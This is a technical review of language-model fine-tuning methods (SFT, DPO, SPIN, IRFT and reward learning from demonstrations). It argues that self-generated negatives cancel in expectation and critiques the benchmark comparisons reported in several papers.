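Fix a prompt $x$ and average the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

As in Goodfellow's proof, the remaining term is the gradient of a total that is always one, so it is zero. The identity holds regardless of the quality of the model or the responses.

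Suppose a model answers the Southampton question with "bus" 90% of the time and "train" 10% of the time, and each answer has its own adjustable score. A step of size one that lowers the log-probability of "bus" reduces its score by 0.1, while one that lowers the log-probability of "train" increases the score of "bus" by 0.9. The small decrease happens nine times as often as the large increase, so the score of "bus" does not change on average.

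The same identity appears in reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE algorithm, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls the "score function estimator", samples a response and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. If every response earns the same reward, no change to the model can increase the expected reward, so the average update is zero. Lowering the probability of every self-generated response is the same as giving each one a reward of −1.

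### What the softmax already subtracts

At each position in a response, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities just as an energy-based model does. If the demonstration has token $k$ at this position, the gradient of its log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(k)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[v=k]-\pi(v).$$

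An SFT step therefore raises the score of the demonstrated token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong token falls the most.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "bus", 0.3 to "train" and 0.1 to "tram", and the demonstration has "train". The table compares the SFT step with steps that also lower the log-probability of one token sampled from the model, with equal weight on both terms.

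| Update | bus | train | tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| With "bus" as the negative (60% of samples) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| With "train" as the negative (30%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With "tram" as the negative (10%) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Average over negatives | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The negative term adds back the probabilities that the SFT gradient subtracts, then subtracts one at the sampled token. This replaces the exact subtraction with a single-sample estimate. In 30% of cases, the sample matches the demonstration and the model learns nothing from the pair.

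In a longer response, the sample and the demonstration usually diverge after a few tokens, and the negative term then acts on contexts that the demonstration doesn't contain. The identity still applies there, because the next-token probabilities sum to one after any prefix. Real networks also share parameters between responses, so an SFT step may raise the probability of some responses that resemble the demonstration, although the total probability of the alternatives has to fall. The average negative term is still zero, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the parameters produce the probabilities.

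### DPO at the first step

At the first step of DPO, the trained model equals the reference model and every pair has a weight $w$ of one half. If the negatives also come from this model, the identity removes their contribution:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]}_{0}\Big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

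The factor is one half when β is 1, the same factor Goodfellow found, and 0.05 when β is 0.1. Optimisers such as AdamW divide each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so a constant factor has little effect in practice.

The result holds for any β, but only while the trained model, the reference model and the source of the negatives are the same. After one update the trained model differs from the reference, and the weights start to vary between pairs, so the average over negatives is no longer a uniform penalty. To extend the result to later steps, one can either remove the weights or show that they stay close to one half.

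### A linear loss removes the weights

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, remove them. Their Theorem 2.4, "(Linear) SPIN is SFT", covers a variant of SPIN that samples a fresh negative from the current model at every step and replaces the logistic loss with a linear one. The loss is then just the implicit reward of the negative minus that of the demonstration. Its gradient, with β set to 1, is

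$$g_{\text{SPIN}}=g_{\text{SFT}}+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model is frozen, so its probability has no gradient, and the rest of the expectation is zero by the identity. The two gradients are equal at every step of training, however far the model has moved from the reference.

Swamy and colleagues prove this by showing that the normalising constant is 1 for responses of any length. For one-token responses, the constant is the sum of the next-token probabilities, which is 1. Adding a token multiplies each response's probability by another set of next-token probabilities, which also sums to 1, so the total stays at 1. They conclude that SPIN uses the model's samples to estimate a constant that is already known.

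Unlike the equivalences between RLHF and maximum likelihood in the same paper, the theorem places no conditions on the model's architecture or capacity. It depends on the linear loss, however, and SPIN as published uses a logistic one.

### A small β keeps the weights near one half

Pan and colleagues keep the logistic loss and study the case where β is small. In their Theorem 4.5, the chosen responses come from a fixed distribution, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the rejected responses come from the current model. The chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt.

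The derivation expands the sigmoid around zero:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac12+\frac{z}{4}+O(z^3).$$

The expansion has no squared term because the sigmoid has an inflection point at zero. Here $z$ is $\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$. Replacing $w$ in the DPO gradient with this expansion splits the gradient into one part from the constant $\tfrac12$ and another from $z/4$.

The constant part is the first-step gradient again, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}$. The other part multiplies two differences, so it has four terms:

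- The demonstration's implicit reward times the gradient of the negative. The two are independent, so the average is the mean reward times zero.
- The negative's implicit reward times its own gradient. This average is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because differentiating the KL divergence gives the log-ratio times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, plus a term that the identity removes.
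- Two terms with the gradient of the demonstration, which change how much weight each demonstration receives.

Pan and colleagues absorb the last two into a small correction, $\epsilon_\beta$, and drop it. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Under this approximation, DPO with fixed demonstrations and on-policy negatives is SFT with a weak pull towards the reference model. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence has a coefficient of 0.05.

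The dropped correction deserves a closer look. Write $\ell(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and $D(x)$ for its average over the model's own responses, which is the KL divergence at that prompt. Each demonstration then has the weight

$$\frac12+\frac{\beta}{4}\big(D(x)-\ell(y_w)\big).$$

The correction varies from one demonstration to another, so it does more than rescale the SFT gradient. After multiplication by β, it is of order β², the same order as the KL term that Pan and colleagues keep. If the model matches the demonstrations exactly, the correction adds a second copy of the KL gradient. DPO then still resembles SFT with a KL penalty, but the penalty's coefficient is β rather than the β/2 in the formula.

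Early in training, the correction should usually be negative, although Pan and colleagues expect it to be positive because the rejected response comes from the trained model. Training raises the probability of demonstrations directly, so their log-ratios grow faster than those of the model's samples. In the three-outcome example from the discussion of energy-based models, with the starting distribution as the reference, the average log-ratio after one step is about 0.04 for the data and 0.01 for the model's samples. The correction mainly reduces the weight of demonstrations the model has already learned.

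The expansion also requires β times the difference in log-ratios to be small, which a small β does not guarantee. With β at 0.1 and a difference of 5 in the demonstration's favour, the exact weight is 0.378 and the linear approximation gives 0.375. With a difference of 20, the approximation gives zero instead of 0.12. For responses of 400 tokens, an average difference of 0.05 per token adds up to 20.

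### Online DPO against continued SFT

Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets. For each prompt, they collected five responses, scored them with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. They then trained one copy of the model with further SFT on the chosen responses, and another with online DPO, which paired the same chosen responses with rejected responses generated by the model during training.

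The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
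| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

On UltraFeedback, online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 24.9 points, and continued SFT raised it by 23.1 points without any negatives. On Open Assistant 2, the gains were 6.3 points for online DPO and 6.0 for SFT. Most of the improvement therefore came from the chosen responses.

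It is harder to say whether the remaining 1.8-point gap on UltraFeedback is real. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, but Pan and colleagues give no error bars. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. It reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates for a similar Llama model trained with DPO, though with another judge and without the length correction. The three seeds had a mean of 33.7 and a standard deviation of 2.5. With that much variation, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so a 1.8-point gap could easily arise by chance. However, some other training methods in the same comparison had standard deviations below 0.8. With variation that low, the standard error would be about 0.6 and the gap would probably be real.

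Online DPO was also slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. This is weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would give, because each group of five scores comes from the same trained models. A small advantage would also be consistent with the theorem, which predicts that online DPO acts like SFT plus a KL pull towards the base model rather than SFT alone. Continued SFT lowered MMLU and IFEval scores on both datasets, and a pull towards the base model should reduce such losses. SFT also used twice the peak learning rate of DPO and a different value for one of the optimiser's averaging constants. An experiment could settle the matter by tuning both methods separately, reporting the spread across seeds and including SFT with an explicit KL penalty.

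### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

If DPO mostly learns from the chosen responses, their quality should matter more than the quality of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues examined this by running ordinary DPO on responses from various other models, which they sorted into five quality levels by reward-model score. Because the responses came from other models, the zero-mean identity does not apply, and the experiments test a broader claim than Theorem 4.5.

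When the rejected responses were always the worst ones from UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen responses were always the best ones, improving the rejected responses from "worst" to "high" lowered the win rate from 36.5 to 33.6. The rejected responses changed more by reward-model score (5.3 points, against 4.0 for the chosen responses), but this change had about a quarter of the effect on the win rate. The contrast was similar on Open Assistant 2, where better chosen responses raised the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9 and varying the rejected responses produced a spread of 1.7 points.

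With UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval all fell at each step as the rejected responses improved. The effect is small, but it does not look like pure noise. Pan and colleagues say that the quality of the rejected responses has no consistent direction of effect, which isn't quite right for this dataset.

They also separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the two responses. Among pairs with similar gaps, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen responses the same and widening the gap with worse rejected responses raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

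One of their results fits the imitation view less well. When they replaced 10% of the high-quality pairs with pairs that included the best of eight responses from the SFT model, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4. Replacing 20% gave 39.2. For low-quality pairs, the same change added only about two points. Their procedure allows the model's response to become the chosen one if it scores higher, although they describe the chosen responses as staying the same. In either case, a reward model picked the best of the eight, so the selected responses were not plain samples from the model, and there is no reason for their gradients to cancel.

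Results from other studies of borrowed pairs differ on whether the chosen responses alone are enough. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of models that fill gaps in code, SFT on the chosen responses matched the best contrastive method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse partly to DPO's tendency to encourage overlong completions, which is a problem in a task that depends on stopping at the right place. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found the opposite. SFT on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made the starting model worse on every evaluation, but DPO with the same chosen responses, and with rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced strong gains in mathematics and code. The report's explanation is that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen,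 so the model had little to gain from copying them, but the contrast with a much weaker model's responses was still useful.

The quality of the chosen responses thus tends to matter most, but it may not when those responses are no better than what the model already produces. Neither study used self-generated negatives, so neither result is direct evidence for or against the cancellation.

### Preference optimisation as likelihood estimation

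Several papers extend the imitation view from demonstration pairs to preference optimisation in general. They treat the chosen responses as data to fit and the rejected responses as a way to estimate a normalising constant.

Chen, Liu and colleagues define a model that combines the implicit reward with a proposal distribution $\mu$, from which the rejected responses come:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

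They then fit $p_\theta$ to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood. This requires $Z_\theta(x)$, which they estimate from the chosen response and one or more samples from $\mu$. With a single sample, the loss is exactly the DPO loss. The derivation uses ranking NCE, which Olmin and colleagues had already connected to contrastive divergence.

If the proposal is the reference model and β is 1, $p_\theta$ is the language model $\pi_\theta$. Its normalising constant is 1, so the samples estimate a value that is already known, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. If β is instead 0.1, $p_\theta$ is a blend of $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model, and its constant generally has to be estimated.

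This reading led Chen, Liu and colleagues to MC-PO, a method for choosing rejected responses. Samples estimate the gradient of the normalising constant best when they come from $p_\theta$, so MC-PO takes several candidates and picks one with probability proportional to its exponentiated implicit reward. This favours "hard negatives", the candidates that the current model rates highly. On the Nectar dataset, which has seven ranked responses per prompt from different models, MC-PO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the Llama model from 33.7 to 35.8 and reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 2.5 to 0.3. Always picking the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave worse and more variable results. With three rejected responses per prompt, MC-PO reached 37.4, while random selection stayed at 34.4. MC-PO took about 30% longer to train than DPO.

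These gains are consistent with the likelihood interpretation, in which a better sample gives a better gradient. But the theory assumes that the chosen responses are samples from the optimal policy, the exact solution of the KL-penalised reward problem. In the experiments, the chosen responses were the top-ranked responses from a mixture of other models.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model may not have a unique maximum likelihood solution. For example, if a dataset compares response A only with B, and C only with D, adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the predictions. The DPO loss can therefore have many minimisers, only one of which matches the true reward up to a constant. Hong and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with an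 energy-based model that always has a unique maximum likelihood solution. Its normalising constant covers all responses, so it constrains the four rewards relative to one another, which the separate comparisons do not. Their training objective, Energy Preference Alignment, outperformed DPO on open benchmarks. The uniqueness result assumes that the energy-based model correctly describes preferences. Rejected responses serve a real purpose in this model because the normalising constant is unknown.

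Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, where they argue that RLHF as a whole imitates the distribution of chosen responses. In their account, fitting a reward model is maximum likelihood estimation of an energy-based model of the chosen responses, and the reinforcement learning step trains a language model to match it. To recover the Bradley–Terry loss, they approximate the reference distribution with just the two responses in each pair, each given a probability of one half, which is a drastic simplification of a distribution over all possible texts.

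Their own method, Direct Imitation Learning (DIL), trains the ratio $\rho_\theta=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ directly. Its default loss is

$$L_{\text{DIL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\rho_\theta(x,y_w)+\tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)^2\Big].$$

If the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, the loss is lowest when $\rho_\theta$ is the chosen distribution divided by the reference distribution, which makes $\pi_\theta$ equal to the chosen distribution. DPO fits the same framework with a different estimator of the ratio. But a judge marked the rejected responses as worse, so they are not representative samples from the reference model. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and one particular response wins 90% of its comparisons. It is 1.8 times as common among the chosen responses as under the reference model, and 0.2 times as common among the rejected ones.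 Exact imitation requires a ratio of 1.8, but the loss pushes the ratio towards 1.8/0.2 = 9.

Xiao and colleagues also ask why SFT on the chosen responses does worse than RLHF if both have the same target. They argue that the two would agree only with full data coverage and unlimited computation. In practice, SFT spreads probability over everything in the data, whereas RLHF minimises the divergence in the other direction and so concentrates on the most rewarded responses.

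In the paper's experiments, DIL scored 49.0 on GSM8K with a Llama-3 model, compared with 46.3 for the SFT model and 38.7 for DPO. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DIL's summaries to the dataset's chosen responses 60% of the time, and DPO's 58% of the time. A perfect copy of the chosen distribution would win only about half of such comparisons. These models therefore either concentrated on the better part of the distribution or moved beyond it, and plain imitation would not explain either. Human judges picked the chosen responses in this dataset, so even a method that only imitates those responses uses the judges' information.

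Recent work on SPIN and its successors largely accepts that training on demonstration pairs, which involve no judge, targets imitation. *IRIS* (2026) describes these methods as minimising various f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects them to adversarial imitation learning, in which a learned reward separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's. *SPACE* (2025) rebuilds the training objective from noise-contrastive estimation and proves that it converges to the data distribution. All three still use self-generated responses, which *SPACE* and *IRIS* justify as a way to learn more from a small set of demonstrations.

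## The view that self-generated negatives get more out of demonstrations

Self-generated negatives could still help a model match the demonstrations more closely than SFT does with the same data. Chen and colleagues argue this using a game between copies of a model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same case in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour and trains a model to maximise it.

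### A game against the previous model

SPIN has two players, both copies of the same language model. The opponent is the model from the previous iteration, $\pi_t$, which answers every prompt $x$ in the dataset. The main player has to distinguish these answers from the demonstrations, using a score $f(x,y)$ that should be high for a demonstration $y$ and low for the opponent's answer $y'$. Training minimises the average of $\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)$, where $\ell$ is a decreasing, convex loss.

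The opponent then needs an update. The next opponent should produce answers that the main player scores highly, without moving too far from $\pi_t$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big).$$

This is the KL-penalised problem from RLHF with $f$ as the reward, so its solution is $\pi_t$ reweighted by $\exp(f/\beta)$. (The SPIN paper writes λ for β.) Chen and colleagues restrict the score to the form $f=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, which makes the solution $\pi_\theta$ itself. The best main player is then also the next opponent, and one loss trains both:

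$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In each iteration, the current model generates one answer per prompt, is trained to minimise this loss, and becomes the new opponent. With the logistic loss, each iteration is a run of DPO that uses the latest model as its reference. Chen and colleagues considered a linear loss but rejected it because the negatives stay fixed within an iteration, so a model could lower the loss forever by driving the negatives' log-probabilities towards minus infinity.

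Their Theorem 5.2 describes where the process stops. It assumes that the loss slopes downward at zero and that the model can represent the data distribution exactly. If the current model already matches the data, no change can lower the loss. Demonstrations and samples are then interchangeable, so any pair is as likely to occur in one order as in the other, and convexity rules out a net gain over the two orders. If the model does not match the data, there is some β for which a better model exists. The proof tries the data distribution itself as the next model and shows that, for β near zero, its loss falls below the starting value at a rate proportional to

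$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}),$$

which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN training stops only when the model matches the data distribution. But the SFT loss has its minimum there too, as they note, so the theorem does not show that SPIN has an advantage over SFT. As in the first step of DPO, the expected SPIN gradient at the start of an iteration is β/2 times the SFT gradient. If SFT had fully converged on these demonstrations, the first SPIN step would be zero on average. Any advantage has to come from the path training takes or from the limits of finite data.

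The shared target also limits what SPIN can achieve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance. Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN as a way to recover "a demonstration-level policy". Five of them also wrote the inverse reinforcement learning paper.

### Benchmark gains over further SFT

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had one epoch (a full pass) of SFT on UltraChat200k. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dataset, so SPIN used no new demonstrations. From the second iteration on, they trained on 100,000 pairs, combining new negatives with those from the previous iteration. The table shows the average score over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with the individual scores on three of them.

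| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 judged pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

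SPIN gained five points overall and outscored a model trained on comparisons judged by GPT-4. School mathematics (GSM8K) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA) account for more than three quarters of the gain, while MMLU fell slightly. In a separate run starting from the pretrained Mistral-7B, second and third epochs of SFT added less than one point to the score after the first.

However, the extra SFT epoch is a weak baseline. It lowered MMLU by 3.0 points and ARC, a test of science questions, by 2.7. That looks more like damage from overfitting or overly large updates than a sign that the model had nothing left to learn. Chen and colleagues report a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SPIN but none for the SFT run, so it is hard to know whether SFT with a lower learning rate would have done better. SPIN also used more computation. Its four iterations processed 700,000 pairs and took about 36 hours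 on eight GPUs, including the time to generate negatives.

Another of their experiments holds the demonstrations and the loss constant. Training longer within iteration 0 brought only modest gains after two epochs and never reached the score of iteration 1, so starting a new iteration helps. The fresh negatives could be the reason, but a new iteration also resets the reference model, which lets the trained model move further from where it began.

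The sample answers suggest that SPIN teaches the demonstrations' style more reliably than their caution. One prompt is about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. In the demonstration, the assistant says it has no access to current data and suggests where to look. The model opens with almost the same disclaimer after iterations 0, 1 and 2, but after iteration 2 it then cites a 2019 PwC report with growth forecasts of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. Chen and colleagues had objected to similarly precise figures in the starting model's answer about Southampton.

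### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A known weakness of copying an expert's actions in reinforcement learning is that the learner trains on situations the expert reached but later has to act in situations its own mistakes create. Language models have a similar problem, because SFT always supplies the demonstrator's previous tokens, while a deployed model continues from its own. Inverse reinforcement learning often does much better than copying in other domains, and Li and colleagues want the same benefit for language models.

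They set up a problem with two levels. The lower level finds the best model for a given reward $r_\phi$, under the usual KL penalty. The upper level adjusts the reward's parameters $\phi$ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible under that model:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

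The lower level has the exact solution from RLHF, in which $\pi_\phi$ is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. This is an energy-based model, and the upper level fits it by maximum likelihood. Writing $\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ for the upper-level objective, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big).$$

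Training raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the model's own responses, although the data contain no comparisons. Li and colleagues believe this contrast helps a model distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Lemma 3.2 in their paper rewrites the gradient without a separate reward. It substitutes DPO's expression for the reward, and the normalising constant cancels between the two averages:

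$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\nabla_\phi\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is zero by the zero-mean identity, so only the SFT gradient remains.

If the reward can be any function, then $\pi_\phi$ can be almost any distribution, and the two-level problem has the same solution as SFT. Li and colleagues give an example where the solutions differ because they limit the reward to a range from 0 to $R$. There are three possible answers, the reference model gives each the same probability, and the only demonstration contains the third. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer. With $R/\beta=2$, the two-level problem gives the third answer a probability of 0.79 and the others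 0.11 each. Without the limit on the reward, the third answer's probability would also approach 1.

### Stale samples, a curved loss and a separate reward

The cancellation holds for the exact gradient in Lemma 3.2, but Li and colleagues' training algorithm, Implicit Reward-learning Fine-Tuning (IRFT), departs from that gradient in two ways. IRFT updates the language model directly, using each batch of generated responses for many training steps before generating more, so most negatives come from an earlier version of the model. It also passes the difference in log-ratios through the logistic loss, which weights pairs unequally. Either departure can stop the negative term from cancelling. SPIN is the special case of IRFT in which the model generates new responses only once per iteration.

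Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point of the two-level problem even with stale samples. Since that problem maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, the result guarantees only that training ends at a point SFT could also have reached. The proof uses the gradient from Lemma 3.2 and does not cover the logistic loss.

Their experiments vary how often the model generates new negatives. They trained Pythia-1.4B and zephyr-7b-sft-full on 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k and measured the Open LLM Leaderboard average. In their evaluation, Pythia started at 37.27 and zephyr at 59.48.

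| New negatives | 1.4B, two epochs | 1.4B, four epochs | 7B, two epochs | 7B, four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per two epochs (SPIN) | 37.35 | 37.18 | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| Five times per two epochs | 37.36 | 37.69 | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Eight times per two epochs | 37.43 | 37.57 | 59.85 | 60.25 |

On the small model, SFT scored 37.27, the same as the starting model, and the best IRFT setting scored 37.69. A gain of 0.42 points is small for the best of several settings, especially when the model answers only about 2% of GSM8K questions correctly. With IRFT, the 7B model rose from 59.48 to 61.03, but this comparison doesn't include continued SFT. Li and colleagues instead cite the SPIN paper's finding that further SFT would make the model worse, so the uncertainty about that baseline also applies to their result. IRFT also beat two iterations of SPIN by only 0.01 points.

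If the gains came from stale negatives, refreshing them more often should bring the results closer to SFT's. The 7B results partly fit this, since the most frequent refreshing gave the smallest gains. But five refreshes did at least as well as one, and the 1.4B results show no such pattern. Li and colleagues attribute the poorer results at eight refreshes to extra variance. The table also includes a partial replication of SPIN, in which the 7B model was 1.5 points above its starting score after the second iteration, compared with 4.0 in the original paper.

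A separately trained reward model is a stronger reply to the objection, because its scores are not normalised log-probabilities. The gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is therefore unknown, and estimating it requires the language model's samples. Li and colleagues' other algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tuning (RFT), alternates between updating a reward model and training the language model to score highly under it. In practice, they ran one round, training the reward model on all the data and then training the language model.

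The test of RFT started from Pythia-1.4B, trained with SFT on the preferred responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A public reward model then selected 10,000 of these responses, and RFT was compared with further SFT on the selection. RFT's responses scored higher on average and won more comparisons, according to the same reward model that had selected the demonstrations. The comparison is fair in that both methods had the selected data, but RFT needs a second model and roughly twice the training time.

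In a related experiment, Li and colleagues measured whether a model gave the preferred response in each test pair a higher log-probability than the rejected one. None of the methods used the rejected responses in training. Models trained with RFT and IRFT gave the preferred responses higher log-probabilities, while those trained with SFT gave the rejected responses higher ones. This is their most direct evidence that a model trained with contrast learns about answers that were not in its training data. Length complicates the result, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. If preferred responses tend to be longer, a model could give them lower log-probabilities for that reason alone.

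### Learning which model wrote an answer

A reward model that separates demonstrations from a language model's outputs can earn a low loss without learning anything about quality. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out that the demonstrator's word choice and formatting usually differ from those of the model being trained. These differences are often the easiest way to tell the two apart. A language model trained on this reward may adopt the demonstrator's formatting without becoming more helpful. The problem gets worse after SFT, when the two sources are closer in quality but still differ in style.

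Their solution uses the demonstrations to train a model with SFT, but leaves them out of reward training. The reward model instead learns to tell the SFT model's samples, labelled good, from the initial model's samples, labelled bad. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so the differences between them should mostly reflect what SFT changed. Finally, the SFT model generates several answers to each prompt and the reward model selects one (best-of-N sampling).

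The demonstrations came from GPT-4. The initial model was GPT-2 for a harmlessness task and Gemma-2B for a helpfulness task. GPT-4 also judged the answers:

| Best-of-N with the new reward model against | Task | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| The SFT model | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-N with a reward model trained on human comparisons | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
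| Best-of-N with a reward model trained on human comparisons | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The wins over SFT are large, but best-of-N sampling chooses from many answers, while the SFT model produces only one. The comparison with the other reward model is fairer because both sides use best-of-N sampling, and its results are mixed. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, which may have favoured a reward model that selects answers resembling GPT-4's own.

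Although it uses only demonstrations, this method is meant to go beyond imitation. An ideal classifier of the two sets of samples has log-odds of $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. This is the implicit reward of the SFT model with β equal to 1. Selecting answers with high log-odds continues in the direction that SFT moved the model, possibly past the demonstrations. If SFT made answers more helpful and longer, selection will favour answers that are even more helpful and even longer. The method therefore relies on SFT having mainly changed the qualities the developer wanted to change.

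### Estimating a constant that equals one

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, keep the language model's log-probability as the score and change the loss. They motivate the change with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The right and wrong answers differ only in their last token, and Guo and colleagues worry that SFT could raise the right token's probability while the wrong one stays likely. The softmax limits this because the probabilities must sum to 1, so once the right token has a probability of 0.9, the wrong one can have at most 0.1.

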